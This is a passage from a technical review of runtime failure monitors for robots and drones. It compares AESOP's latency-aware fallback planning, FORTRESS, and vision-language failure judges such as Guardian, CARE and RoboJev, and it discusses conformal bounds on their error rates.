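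False alarms also became more common on unfamiliar roads. When Sinha and colleagues removed from the store all normal scenes from the routes where anomalies occurred, the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 19% for Mistral and from 5% to 57% for CLIP, a model that computes embeddings directly from images. They attribute CLIP's rise to differences in appearance, which they say do not affect the text-based detectors. But Mistral's false-alarm rate still nearly quadrupled, so the slow tier would receive many more queries in a new neighbourhood.

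### Deciding whether an anomaly matters

After an alarm, the language model receives the list of objects, the robot's task and the available fallbacks, such as landing in a field. It replies that the robot should either continue or switch to a specific fallback.

To test this judgement, Sinha and colleagues gave several models harmless anomalies from the air-taxi scenarios, such as a plane on a known flight path, and dangerous ones, such as a fighter jet. In the table, detection means choosing a fallback for a dangerous anomaly, and a false alarm means choosing one for a harmless anomaly. Both rates are calculated over individual scenes, not rollouts. "With reasoning" means the model assessed each object in turn before answering.

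| Language model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 52% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 54% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with reasoning | 82% | 28% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 6% | 79% |
| GPT-4 with reasoning | 89% | 10% | 90% |

A small model was enough to detect that a scene was unusual, but Llama 2, the only small model tested on judging danger, was close to chance at identifying dangerous scenes. It chose a fallback for about half of the scenes, whether they were dangerous or not. Reasoning raised GPT-4's detection rate by 24 percentage points and its false-alarm rate by only 4. In the easier warehouse scenarios, GPT-4 made no errors with or without reasoning, while GPT-3.5 with reasoning still raised false alarms for 52% of harmless anomalies.

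These rates exclude dangers the fast tier misses. The test also covered only the choice between continuing and falling back, so it does not measure how often a model picks the right fallback.

### Keeping the fallbacks within reach

A drone that keeps flying while the language model generates its answer may pass the only field where it could have landed. AESOP prevents this with model predictive control, in which the controller plans a short way ahead, executes only the first action and then plans again. For each fallback, the engineer defines a recovery region where the vehicle must be able to stay once it enters, as a drone can after landing.

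At each time step, the planner computes a nominal plan towards the goal and a recovery plan for each fallback, all over a horizon of T steps. Each recovery plan must end in its region, and all plans must respect the vehicle's physical limits. If u⁰(k) is the nominal plan's action at step k and uⁱ(k) is the action in the plan for fallback i, two more constraints apply:

u⁰(0) = uⁱ(0) for every fallback i,

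uⁱ(k) = uʲ(k) for all fallbacks i and j during the first K steps.

Here K is the longest time the language model may take to answer, counted in steps. Among all sets of plans that satisfy these constraints, the planner picks the one with the best nominal plan. A flight then proceeds as follows:

1. As long as there is no alarm, the drone executes the first action of the nominal plan and replans. The recovery plans begin with the same action, so taking it cannot put their regions out of reach.
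2. When the fast tier raises an alarm, the program fixes the list of fallbacks that are feasible at that moment and sends the query to the language model.
3. During the wait, the planner keeps the recovery plans identical for whatever remains of the K steps. It shortens both K and T by one at every step, so the deadlines stay where they were.
4. If the answer names a fallback, the planner drops the others and steers the drone into the chosen region. If the answer is to continue, normal planning resumes.

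The recovery plans have to be identical during the wait because the model has not yet chosen a fallback. Suppose a drone could land in a field on its left or a car park on its right. If it turned left at once, the car park might be out of reach by the time the model answered. The plans therefore share a first part that keeps both sites within reach, then branch. In the simulated flights, the drone slowed down and descended during the wait. This behaviour came from the constraints rather than an explicit rule, since a fast drone would have overshot one of its options.

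A longer wait leaves less time for the rest of the manoeuvre. In the simulations, the horizon is 4 seconds and the wait is 1.5 seconds, so the drone has about 2.5 seconds to fly from the branching point into its recovery region.

### What the theorem guarantees

Sinha and colleagues prove that, under two main conditions, the vehicle never violates its physical limits and at least one fallback is feasible at every moment. The planning problem must have a solution at the start for at least one set of fallbacks, and the language model must always answer within K steps. They also prove that, under the same conditions, if the model chooses a fallback after an alarm at step t, the vehicle is inside that fallback's recovery region from step t + T + 1 onwards.

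The proof reuses the previous plan. After the vehicle executes the first action of a recovery plan, the rest of the plan still leads into the region. The remaining plan is one step shorter than the full horizon, but the vehicle can remain in the region, so the planner can add an action that keeps it there. A valid plan therefore exists at the next step and, by the same argument, at every later step. After an alarm, the planner shortens the horizon by one step each time, so it does not need the extra action.

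The argument also assumes that the planner's model of the vehicle is exact. The model used for the real drone left out ground effect, the extra lift a drone gets close to a surface. That lift pushed the drone upwards as it tried to land on its alternative site. The motion-capture system tracking the drone also had a blind spot there, and the drone made a small jump before it landed.

The theorem guarantees that the vehicle reaches the chosen fallback, but not that the model chose correctly. The drone could fly to a roof full of people, or resume its approach after the model dismisses a fire as harmless, without violating any condition of the theorem. Only one fallback is sure to be feasible, and it might be the wrong one for the hazard, although Sinha and colleagues found that several hand-designed fallbacks stayed feasible in practice. They list the correctness of the model's choices among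 the questions that need further analysis.

### The 500 simulated flights

To measure the benefit of planning for the language model's delay, Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 drone flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared after 1 to 4 seconds. The drone could fall back to either of two grassy fields, a rooftop or a car park. A flight counted as a success if the drone reached the fallback the language model chose.

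| Planner | Flights that reached the chosen fallback |
|---|---|
| AESOP | 100% |
| Fallback plans that ignore the wait | 23% |
| No fallback plans before the answer | 15% |

The middle row shows the earlier method of Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), which always keeps a route to safety open. Here it continued towards the goal until the language model answered. In one flight, the model chose a grassy field that the drone could have reached when the alarm was raised. By the time the answer came, the drone could reach only the rooftop or the car park, and it crashed while trying to turn back.

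AESOP's 100% is what the theorem predicts when its conditions hold, so it mainly confirms that the program matches the proof. The 23% is more informative because it shows that fallback plans were only slightly better than none when the planner ignored a 1.5-second delay.

### Assumed and measured waiting times

The simulations assumed that the language model answers within 1.5 seconds. Sinha and colleagues took this figure from another team's report on querying GPT-4 with conversational prompts. Their own measurements on a small onboard computer showed much longer response times.

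| Component | Mean time |
|---|---|
| Planner | 0.023 s |
| Object detector | 0.025 s |
| MPNet embedding | 0.028 s |
| Mistral embedding | 0.32 s |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with reasoning, queried over a network | 3.1 s |
| GPT-4 with reasoning, queried over a network | 18.9 s |

The object detector and MPNet together take about 0.05 seconds, so the loop can comfortably run at ten steps per second. Mistral's embeddings were far better on the driving images, but using it would limit the loop to about three steps per second.

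GPT-4 with reasoning was the most accurate judge in the air-taxi test, but it was too slow for the drone. It took more than 12 times as long as the simulations assumed, and its average answer would have arrived almost 9 seconds after the end of the 10-second planning horizon used in the real flights. Those flights used GPT-3.5 Turbo with reasoning instead, with a speed limit of 1 metre per second. In the air-taxi test, that model had raised false alarms for 28% of harmless anomalies.

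To choose K for these flights, Sinha and colleagues sent 500 queries to GPT-3.5 and took the 95th percentile of the response times, 4.3 seconds. About one query in twenty took longer, so the theorem's condition would fail after roughly one alarm in twenty. No answer came late during the flights, but there were few flights. AESOP has no rule for a late answer, and Sinha and colleagues leave an automatic fallback after a timeout to future work.

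The flights also used a different alarm threshold from the standard 95th percentile. Sinha and colleagues recorded a second set of scenes with unfamiliar or misplaced objects and set the threshold so that the alarm caught at least 90% of the anomalies in those scenes. Unlike the standard method, this requires recorded anomalies. The flights covered a normal landing, the harmless keyboard, an occupied landing site, and a case where the alternative site was also occupied. The drone responded correctly in each scenario, which shows that the parts work together on real hardware but does not give a useful estimate of the error rate.

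### Reasoning before the alarm

AESOP can only fall back to places an engineer has defined in advance, and its planner does not check the route for hazards such as a burning roof. FORTRESS, a later system from the same group, addresses both problems (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025, *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*). It runs the slow models during normal operation, so that their results are ready when an alarm comes.

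During the flight, a VLM searches the camera image for places that fit a description such as "empty flat roofs", and the program stores their coordinates. Each query took 5.8 seconds on the drone. Another model lists general dangers, such as high temperature or people nearby. Making this list took 3.7 seconds with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 15.7 seconds with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The program computes an embedding for each danger and sets a threshold distance so that nearly all known safe scenes lie farther away. A new place counts as unsafe if its description is closer to a danger than this threshold. In a test with a four-legged robot, a person and a ladder each counted as safe, but a person standing on a ladder matched the danger "worker injury".

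After the alarm, FORTRESS only has to check places against the stored dangers, which took 0.011 seconds, and plan a route, which took 1.28 seconds. In a simulated city, it found a safe route to a rooftop in more than 90% of cases. A planner based on AESOP, with the same search for landing places added, sometimes flew close to a fire engine or a rooftop party.

Ganai and colleagues also report that the embedding check identifies unsafe scenes more accurately than querying a language model at the moment of danger. Depending on the test, the best embedding models averaged 90% to 97% across safe and unsafe scenes, while the best language model averaged 83% to 87%. No embedding model was best on every test. One from Voyage AI scored 97% on boat scenes but 73% on the four-legged robot, so an engineer would have to test several on their own robot.

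The shorter wait has drawbacks. FORTRESS relies on another monitor to decide that the robot needs a fallback, so it omits the step in which AESOP dismisses harmless anomalies, such as a keyboard. It also searches for a route only after the alarm and may find none, for instance when every roof is occupied. AESOP always keeps at least one fallback within reach, although that fallback may be less suitable.

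### The same design on a boat

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) adapts AESOP's sequence for a small unmanned boat. After an alert, a VLM receives a camera image with up to 15 numbered paths across open water. It picks one or has the boat hold its position until a human operator takes over. Unlike AESOP, this system has a timeout rule. If the VLM's answer is invalid or does not arrive in time, the boat holds its position and notifies the operator.

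The study also tested how good the model's choices were, which AESOP's theorem does not cover. At least 11 people rated the possible actions in each of 40 harbour scenes, which included fires, warning signs, divers' flags and people in the water. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5 with low reasoning effort and a majority vote of three answers, picked an action acceptable to the raters in 68% of scenes. Always holding position, the default after a timeout, was acceptable in 45%, and always taking the path furthest to starboard in 50%. With so few scenes the uncertainty ranges overlap, but there is little doubt that the best model often chose badly.

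The models were better at describing a hazard than at choosing a path around it. The best average score for describing the hazard, its consequences and a sensible response was 0.87 out of 1. Most of the poor descriptions involved small or distant cues, such as a diver's flag that a model described as an ordinary buoy.

Christensen and colleagues then ran the system five times on the water, with GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. The model took about 30 seconds to answer. The team raised each alert by hand, so these runs did not test the fast tier.

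### Waiting times since 2024

The delays in these later studies vary widely, mostly with how much the model reasons. The prompts also differ, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Model and task | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Ganai and colleagues | GPT-4o, yes-or-no answer on whether a scene is safe | 0.5 s |
| Ganai and colleagues | o3-mini, the same question | 3.2 s |
| Christensen and colleagues | GPT-4.1, hazard and choice of path | 5.7 s |
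| Christensen and colleagues | GPT-5, minimal reasoning, the same task | 7.1 s |
| Christensen and colleagues | GPT-5, high reasoning, the same task | 59.2 s |

GPT-4o answered in half a second, within the 1.5 seconds that AESOP's simulations assumed, but its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe scenes, was only 61% to 76%. The slower o3-mini reached 83% to 87%. On the boat, using a slower model helped much less. GPT-4.1's description score was 0.83 after 5.7 seconds, and GPT-5's was 0.87 after almost a minute. Christensen and colleagues recommend a model that answers within 10 seconds by default, and a slower one when there is enough time.

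A ten-second delay is still far too long for a car. According to *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), earlier monitors based on language models are too slow for the sub-second limit for use on the road. The paper evaluates a 7-billion-parameter VLM that would run beside the car's controller and hand over to a fail-safe when it detects an anomaly. *RC-NF* (2026) makes a similar point about robot arms, naming Sentinel among the systems whose delay of several seconds hinders timely intervention. Its monitor learns how the robot and the relevant objects normally move together during a task and scores departures from that pattern. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) puts the monitor's response time below 100 milliseconds, fast enough to trigger replanning without waiting for a language model.

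## Guardian and CARE: how well vision-language models judge robot failures

Sentinel and AESOP both leave the hardest judgements to a general-purpose model, and the models they used are now at least two years old. Since then, Guardian has trained a VLM specifically on robot failures, and CARE has replaced the VLM with geometric measurements. New tests also cover general-purpose models from 2026.

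### Turning successes into failures

Most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations, because failures are slow and sometimes dangerous to collect. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) therefore turns successful demonstrations into failures. It distinguishes execution failures, in which the robot does not complete a subtask such as grasping a cup, from planning failures, in which the list of subtasks is already wrong before the robot moves. Planning failures can happen when a language model writes the plan.

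In the RLBench simulator, the team took successful scripted runs from 52 tasks and made a randomly chosen subtask fail in each run. The gripper might fail to close, close in slightly the wrong place, handle the wrong object, or leave the right object in the wrong position.

To create examples of failure from BridgeDataV2, a public collection of real robot demonstrations, Pacaud and colleagues kept the images and usually changed the instruction so that it no longer matched the action. They considered image-editing models too physically unreliable to fake a different action. In other examples, they replaced the last image with the first, as if the robot had achieved nothing. For planning failures, they only had to change the text, such as by deleting a step, swapping two steps or naming a different object.

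Each example also has a written explanation, about 118 tokens (word fragments) long. A larger VLM, InternVL3-38B, generated the explanations from the images, the instruction and facts about the scene, including the reason for the failure. Because the model was given the answer, it could reach the right conclusion even when the images barely showed the mistake.

The resulting dataset, GuardianFail-36k, contains 36,876 examples, about half of them successes. Of the 30,876 training examples, 18,166 come from simulation and 12,710 from real recordings. About two thirds concern execution and the rest planning.

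### Accuracy against GPT-4o

Guardian is a version of the open model InternVL3-8B that Pacaud and colleagues trained on this dataset. Training took six hours on four H100 graphics processors. To check a subtask, Guardian receives images from before and after it, writes an explanation and gives a verdict. Earlier judges often combined all camera views into one grid image. Supplying the images separately raised Guardian's accuracy on execution from 74% to 83%.

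The next table compares Guardian with GPT-4o and Cosmos-Reason2, an Nvidia model for reasoning about physical scenes, on three sets of real images that were not in Guardian's training data.

| Test set | Examples | GPT-4o | Cosmos-Reason2 | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFail, execution | 153 | 80% | 78% | 86% |
| RoboFail, planning | 30 | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| UR5-Fail, execution | 140 | 77% | 59% | 77% |
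| UR5-Fail, planning | 140 | 85% | 67% | 89% |
| RoboVQA, execution | 357 | 79% | 76% | 85% |

Guardian beat GPT-4o by six points on execution in RoboFail and RoboVQA, but only matched it in UR5-Fail. That tie matters because UR5-Fail is the closest of the three to a monitor's real work. Its execution examples come from a policy running on a real arm, while in RoboFail people steered the robot. On planning in RoboFail, the two models' scores differed by only one example.

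Pacaud and colleagues also tried Sentinel's prompt with GPT-4o. The prompt lowered accuracy from 79% to 66% on RoboVQA and from 85% to 62% on planning in UR5-Fail. They attribute the drop to the prompt constraining the model's reasoning, but it may also have occurred because the prompt was designed for video of a whole rollout rather than before-and-after images.

### The failures Guardian misses

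Across four test sets, Guardian missed 24% of execution failures and raised false alarms on 9% of successful subtasks. It missed 15% of faulty plans and rejected 8% of valid ones.

But the false-alarm rate applies to each subtask. If a task has five subtasks and the errors are independent, a 9% rate would cause at least one false alarm in 38% of fully successful rollouts.

Guardian's misses are concentrated in one type of failure. It caught 89% of imprecise grasps and pushes, but only 61% of the cases in which the right object ended up in the wrong place or state. This is the blanket problem from Sentinel, and catching such failures is the main reason for having a slow tier. Guardian also caught 96% of the failures in which nothing had changed, but that figure probably overstates its ability, because the two pictures in the real-image examples are identical, whereas a robot that tries and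 fails usually moves something, even if only its own arm.

An annotator read 300 of Guardian's explanations to find where the errors begin. When the verdict was wrong, the first mistake was in the description of the images in 68% to 93% of cases, depending on the test set. In the rest, Guardian described the images correctly but made a mistake in reasoning from the description. The verdict always matched the explanation's conclusion, although this doesn't prove that the explanation determined the verdict.

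### The effect on task success

Pacaud and colleagues then added Guardian to 3D-LOTUS++, a robot system in which a language model plans the subtasks and a separate policy carries them out. After a "failure" verdict, the system replans or repeats the subtask, up to three times, using Guardian's explanation as a hint. On ten new simulated tasks, average success rose from 45% to 54%.

They also tested three tasks on a real arm. In half of the attempts, a person disturbed the scene by moving an object or swapping it for the wrong one.

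| Judge | Successes, normal conditions | Successes, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| InternVL3-8B, not trained on failures | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Trained on failures, verdict only | 41 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Guardian, with explanations | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

In normal conditions, the untrained judge did more harm than good. Pacaud and colleagues explain that it was poor at telling successes from failures, so it presumably interrupted attempts that were going well. In disturbed scenes, it nearly tripled the number of successes. Most of those attempts were failing anyway, so even a poor judge's alarms would often be right. An engineer therefore needs to know how often the robot fails before deciding whether a judge is accurate enough to be useful.

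Some of the improvement over having no judge comes from the chance to try again. All three judges allow retries, so the rise from 28 successes with one judge to 44 with another is better evidence of the value of good judgement than the rise from 34 with no judge to 44.

### Do synthetic failures resemble real ones?

Pacaud and colleagues checked this by running 3D-LOTUS++ on 92 simulated tasks and labelling three failures per task by hand. The failure types occurred in proportions similar to those in the synthetic data. This result is reassuring, but the check covered only one policy in one simulator, and failures of the same type can look very different on camera.

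*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) is a much broader test, and its results are less favourable. It contains 2,197 finished attempts from 14 public sources, and about three quarters of the failures happened naturally rather than by design. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successes that the judge correctly accepts. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%, however many failures the test contains.

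Guardian averaged 63%. It scored highest on two datasets that Pacaud and colleagues had built, with 85% on failures from its own BridgeDataV2 set and 74% on UR5-Fail. It scored 50% on PhAIL, which consists of real policy rollouts on a different arm. Navasardyan and colleagues also found that specialised training made models worse in all five cases where they could compare a model with its version before that training.

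This seems to contradict Pacaud and colleagues, who raised InternVL3-8B's average accuracy on UR5-Fail from 73% to 83% by training it. The format of the tests may explain some of the disagreement, since Guardian learned from images before and after a single subtask, while most of FailBench is video of whole attempts. Navasardyan and colleagues suggest another reason, that a model can learn to recognise traces of how someone constructed a failure. A good score on synthetic failures is therefore weak evidence that a judge will catch a different policy's failures, and an engineer would need to test it on real failures of the policy it will monitor.

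### A sensible action for the wrong instruction

A robot told to lift the red block may competently lift the blue one. In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) call this a semantic misalignment failure. They produced examples by pairing successful demonstrations with a different instruction from the same category, so "rotate the block right" might become "rotate the block left". The motion in these examples is always competent, so the judge can find the mistake only by comparing the motion with the instruction.

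Their model starts from PaliGemma 2, a VLM with 3 billion parameters. After training it on these examples, they attached three small classifiers to different layers of the network. Each classifier gets one vote, the VLM's own answer counts as two, and the majority decides.

The rates below follow from the precision and recall that Grislain and colleagues report. The researchers used one camera in the simulated test and two in the real test, for which they retrained the classifiers on real recordings.

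| Judge | Simulation: missed failures / false alarms | Real robot: missed failures / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6% / 75% | 5% / 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59% / 8% | 9% / 40% |
| I-FailSense | 13% / 6% | 21% / 30% |

In simulation, GPT-4o was 58% accurate and rejected most successes, while Qwen was 68% accurate and accepted most failures. On real images, Qwen's main problem was instead false alarms. A judge's bias in simulation therefore may not carry over to the real robot.

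I-FailSense was clearly the best of the three in simulation, but on real images its overall accuracy was 74%, about the same as Qwen's 75%. Grislain and colleagues also report that it caught 89% of failures in a different simulator, most of them physical mistakes such as dropped objects. That test contained no successes, so it could not measure false alarms. On FailBench, which contains both successes and failures, a released version of the model scored 50%, no better than chance.

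### Current models on finished attempts

The best judge in FailBench was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, with an average balanced accuracy of 77%. Gemma 4, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters, averaged 75%, and GPT-4o averaged 69%. Scores varied widely between sources. Gemini scored 90% on one source but only 60% on an assembly task in which success depends on whether small parts have made proper contact. No other model scored higher on that task.

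FailBench reports the two kinds of error separately for only one source, a set of 30 attempts that all failed. Gemma missed 27% of them, GPT-4o 47%, Gemini 60% and Guardian 70%. In a second run with different settings, Gemini missed 43%, so these rates are rough. They fit a pattern that Navasardyan and colleagues found in Gemma's written reasoning, where the model tended to default to success when the evidence was unclear. More reasoning effort did not correct this, and wrong answers tended to have longer reasoning.

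Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini pick out the part of the image that would decide the verdict, then judge the video cropped to that part. This raised its average score slightly, by 2.3 points. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

Chen (2026) tested newer models in *RoboJev*, again measuring balanced accuracy. One test used 268 attempts by the SO-101, a low-cost arm, and the other used 459 attempts from various labs and robots. Chen's own judge, also called RoboJev, is a VLM with 27 billion parameters trained on about 52,600 robot episodes, including some from the same source as the SO-101 test.

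| Judge | Images per attempt | SO-101 arm | Various labs and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93% | 78% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 93% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 92% | 74% |
| RoboJev before robot training | 10 or more | 88% | 79% |
| RoboJev | 10 or more | 95% | 78% |

The newest models are impressive on the SO-101, particularly as they saw only four images of each attempt. Those attempts come from ArmnetBench, which FailBench also uses. On FailBench's selection of ArmnetBench attempts, GPT-4o scored 69% and Gemini 3 Flash 71%. The gap is large, but not all of it is progress, because the two tests selected different attempts. Across different labs and robots, even the newest models misjudged more than a fifth of attempts on average. More images might help them. Robot training improved RoboJev on the arm it had trained for but not elsewhere, which is broadly consistent with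 FailBench's results.

Chen does not report misses and false alarms separately. RoboJev often underestimated the probability of success for unfamiliar robots, which suggests a bias towards false alarms, the opposite of Gemma's.

Some attempts cannot be judged from video. Chen also had a person label 200 clips from public datasets, and for 65 of them the person could not tell whether the robot had succeeded. The newest models were right on 93% to 94% of the other 135, but a monitor on a real robot would also have to handle the unclear cases.

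Specialised models for physical reasoning have not shown an advantage. *RoboReward* (2026) ranks models by how accurately they score a robot's progress on a five-point scale. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which is built for robots, came 11th, behind GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and one place ahead of Gemini 3 Flash. It scored some videos too high and others too low, giving full marks when a drawer stayed shut and two out of five when the robot opened the drawer.

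### Judging an attempt in progress

In all of these tests, the model judges whether a finished attempt succeeded. That judgment is of little use halfway through an attempt. Chen's prompt, for example, counts an unfinished attempt as a failure, so a correct answer would raise an alarm on almost every healthy rollout until the last moment. A runtime monitor has to judge whether the robot is still on course, which requires some idea of what the scene should look like at that point. Guardian avoids the problem by waiting until the end of each subtask, when there is a definite result to check.

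Errors also accumulate when checks are frequent. *PLanAR* (2026) describes a system in which VLMs plan a robot's actions and check each one. With GPT-5.2 or Qwen-VL-Max in every role, the robot almost never completed a sorting task, mainly because the models were unreliable and often hallucinated when checking the state of the scene. If each check is right half the time, the chance of getting six in a row right is less than 2%. Gemini Flash was the most reliable single model in this system. None of these studies tests one model on the same rollouts both midway and at the end, so they don't measure how much harder it is to judge a rollout midway.

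### CARE's checks at critical moments

*CARE* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that helps a VLA recover from mistakes, and directly compares a VLM with geometric measurements for checks during a task. At the start, GPT-4.1 divides the task into stages and specifies each stage's instruction, the geometric relations to monitor, the condition for finishing and the corrections to try. The robot then follows this plan without querying GPT-4.1 again.

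The monitor runs a check at these moments:

- when the gripper closes on an object or releases it;
- shortly before such a moment, if the robot could still adjust its approach;
- every 50 actions, in stages whose end does not involve the gripper.

This schedule differs from AESOP's, in which an unusual scene triggers the slow tier. A robot that puts a cup in the wrong place may never look unusual, but it still has to open its gripper, which triggers a check. The drawback is that an arm could knock something over between checks.

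At each check, one vision model outlines the gripper, the object and the target in the camera image, and another estimates their depth. The program combines the results into 3D points and applies simple rules. After a grasp, it orders another attempt if

‖g − p‖ > δ, or n₁ · n₂ ≥ 0, or w ≤ ε.

Here g is the centre of the grasp and p is the centre of the object, so the first condition means the gripper is too far from the object. The vectors n₁ and n₂ are the directions of the object's surface at the two contact points, and the second condition means the fingers are not on opposing sides. The last condition means the gripper's width w is so small that it has closed on nothing. Xiao and colleagues set the distance tolerances from earlier rollouts, and the same rules apply to every task that involves grasping.

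For comparison, they gave GPT-4.1 the same observations at the same moments and labelled the correct decisions by hand. The first three tasks are simulated and the last two are real.

| Task | GPT-4.1: accuracy | Geometry: accuracy | GPT-4.1: time | Geometry: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a pot | 80% | 98% | 2.32 s | 0.24 s |
| Place two shoes | 85% | 95% | 2.51 s | 0.25 s |
| Hand over a block | 50% | 96% | 4.53 s | 0.24 s |
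| Pass two toys | 70% | 86% | 3.77 s | 0.24 s |
| Stack two bowls | 72% | 94% | 3.89 s | 0.24 s |
| Average | 71% | 94% | 3.40 s | 0.24 s |

The geometric monitor was more accurate than GPT-4.1 on every task and 14 times as fast. If errors were independent, six checks in a row would all be right 68% of the time with the geometric monitor and 13% of the time with GPT-4.1. Xiao and colleagues count false alarms and missed corrections together as errors, although their consequences differ. A false alarm wastes a few seconds on a correction, while a miss lets the robot carry on without the object. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and a newer model might narrow the accuracy gap.

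CARE as a whole raised task success by an average of 14.5 percentage points in simulation and 15.9 on real robots. The monitor accounts for only part of this gain, because Xiao and colleagues also trained the VLA on demonstrations of correcting mistakes. They separated the two effects on five simulated tasks with π₀, a widely used VLA. Monitoring and correction instructions alone raised success from 32% to 36%, the extra training alone raised it to 41%, and the two together raised it to 55%. Alarms evidently help much more when the robot has learned how to correct its mistakes. Xiao and colleagues did not run the robot with GPT-4.1 as the monitor, so nobody knows how many of these successes depended on the better checks.

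### When language reasoning is worth the wait

Whether the gripper is holding the pot depends on distances and contact, so CARE's measurements are the better way to check it. Measuring would be harder with the blanket, which has no fixed shape or obvious centre, and each new skill needs its own rules. A VLM is more flexible in such cases, and it isn't necessarily slow. RoboJev takes about 0.26 seconds on an H100, nearly as fast as CARE's geometry, because it outputs a single probability without writing any reasoning.

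In Guardian's results, written reasoning adds little to this kind of check. Pacaud and colleagues trained one version on the explanations but had it answer immediately. It took 0.68 seconds and reached 81% accuracy on execution, compared with 4.3 seconds and 83% for the version that wrote its explanation first. Most of Guardian's errors begin with misreading the image, so more reasoning is unlikely to correct many of them.

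In AESOP's air-taxi test, by contrast, GPT-4 worked from a correct written description of the scene, and reasoning made it clearly better at judging danger. Reasoning seems most useful when the model has clear facts but has to work out what they mean.

CARE does its language reasoning before the robot moves, when a delay of a few seconds matters little. The plan then stays fixed, so if GPT-4.1 names the wrong target, the geometric monitor will check for the wrong placement. A planning check like Guardian's could look for this error before the robot moves, though Guardian missed 37% of the plans that named the wrong object.

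## Policy steering with a calibrated verifier: error bounds on a model's verdict

The error rates of Guardian, GPT-4o and the other judges were measured on particular test sets. An engineer would rather have a bound on the error rate that holds on their own robot, like the one a conformal threshold gives for a fast score. If a judge answers only "ok" or "failure", the engineer can measure its error rate but has no threshold for adjusting it.

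### What testing a bare verdict can prove

Suppose a judge has a true false-alarm rate of p, and the engineer tries it on n successful rollouts. The chance of seeing no false alarm at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If none occurs, the engineer can reject, with 95% confidence, every p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. What remains is

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

In Sentinel's chair experiment, GPT-4o raised no false alarms in 10 successes, which gives a one-sided upper bound of 26% on its false-alarm rate. (The 31% given earlier is the top of the two-sided interval.) Certifying a rate of at most 5% requires 59 successes with no false alarms, or 93 with one.

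Even a good judge often fails this test. A judge with a true false-alarm rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of raising no false alarms on 59 successes. If it fails, the engineer can only change the prompt or the model and test again on new rollouts, because a prompt chosen for its results on the old rollouts will look better than it is.

If the judge gives a score, the engineer can set the threshold at the highest score among the 59 successes. The 5% bound then holds with the same 95% confidence however poor the judge is, though a poor judge will miss many failures at that threshold. The conformal rule's minimum of 19 rollouts is a weaker standard, since the true false-alarm rate still exceeds 5% in 38% of calibration sets of that size.

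### Getting a score from a judge

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt asks for a one-letter answer, the probability of the letter for "failure" can serve as a score. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that some vendors, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, let users read these probabilities, but an engineer cannot count on this for every model. Each probability also depends on the text before it. Once the model has written that the robot is stuck, it gives the letter for "failure" a probability close to 1, even if the video was unclear.

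The prompt can instead ask the model to state its confidence. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Uncertainty-based Failure Detection for Closed-Loop LLM Planners*, compared stated confidence with token probability using LLaVA, an open VLM, on 142 recorded states of a robot arm. With a prompt that described the expected result, LLaVA was right 57% of the time and gave a usable confidence figure in only 46% of cases. The researchers then withheld more and more of its least certain answers and averaged the accuracy of those that were left. Ranking by token probability raised the average to 65%, while ranking by stated confidence lowered it to 44%. Newer models may be better at stating their confidence, and in a 2026 experiment with Gemini, described below, stated confidence did better than token probability.

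Zheng and colleagues also tested a cut-off on a real robot arm, with a person deciding whenever the entropy of LLaVA's answer (how evenly the probability is spread over the options) exceeded 0.6. This happened in 22% to 32% of cases, depending on the task. LLaVA's accuracy on the rest was 76% to 81%, compared with 26% to 58% when it judged every case. The cut-off carries no guarantee, and they suggest setting it with conformal prediction.

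The share of "failure" votes over several prompts works with any model, but it is coarse, since three prompts give only four levels, from zero votes to three. The table uses the error rates of Claude's three prompts on Sentinel's blanket task and assumes the prompts' errors are independent.

| Votes needed for an alarm | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 40% | almost 100% |
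| 2 of 3 | 6% | 93% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.3% | 56% |

A 5% target rules out the majority vote, and requiring all three votes lowers detection by 37 points. More prompts would give finer levels, but each vote requires a query. Using different models for the votes may not help much. Navasardyan and colleagues found that a majority vote of the three strongest judges in FailBench reached a balanced accuracy of 78%, against 76% for the best one alone. The gain was small even though the judges mostly made different mistakes; any two shared an average of 28% of their combined errors.

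A model can also estimate task progress. Progress is low early in every healthy rollout, so the monitor has to compare the estimate with the progress successful rollouts had made by the same time. As a result, it can wrongly flag a rollout that is slow but will succeed.

A score lets the engineer trade misses against false alarms, but it cannot separate cases that the judge scores alike. On FailBench's assembly attempts, the 13 judges averaged 52% balanced accuracy. A threshold would help little there, because successes and failures would probably get similar scores.

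### One score per episode

A slow tier usually judges a rollout more than once, and each query is another chance of a false alarm. As with the fast score, the remedy is to keep only the worst value. If s₁ to sₙ are the judge's failure scores at the n queries of a rollout, the episode's score is

S = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ).

Each successful calibration rollout contributes one value of S, and the conformal rule sets a threshold from these values. The bound then covers the whole episode, however strongly the model's answers depend on one another. When scores are coarse, many rollouts tie. The bound still holds if an alarm requires a score strictly above the threshold, but the monitor may then raise alarms less often than the target allows.

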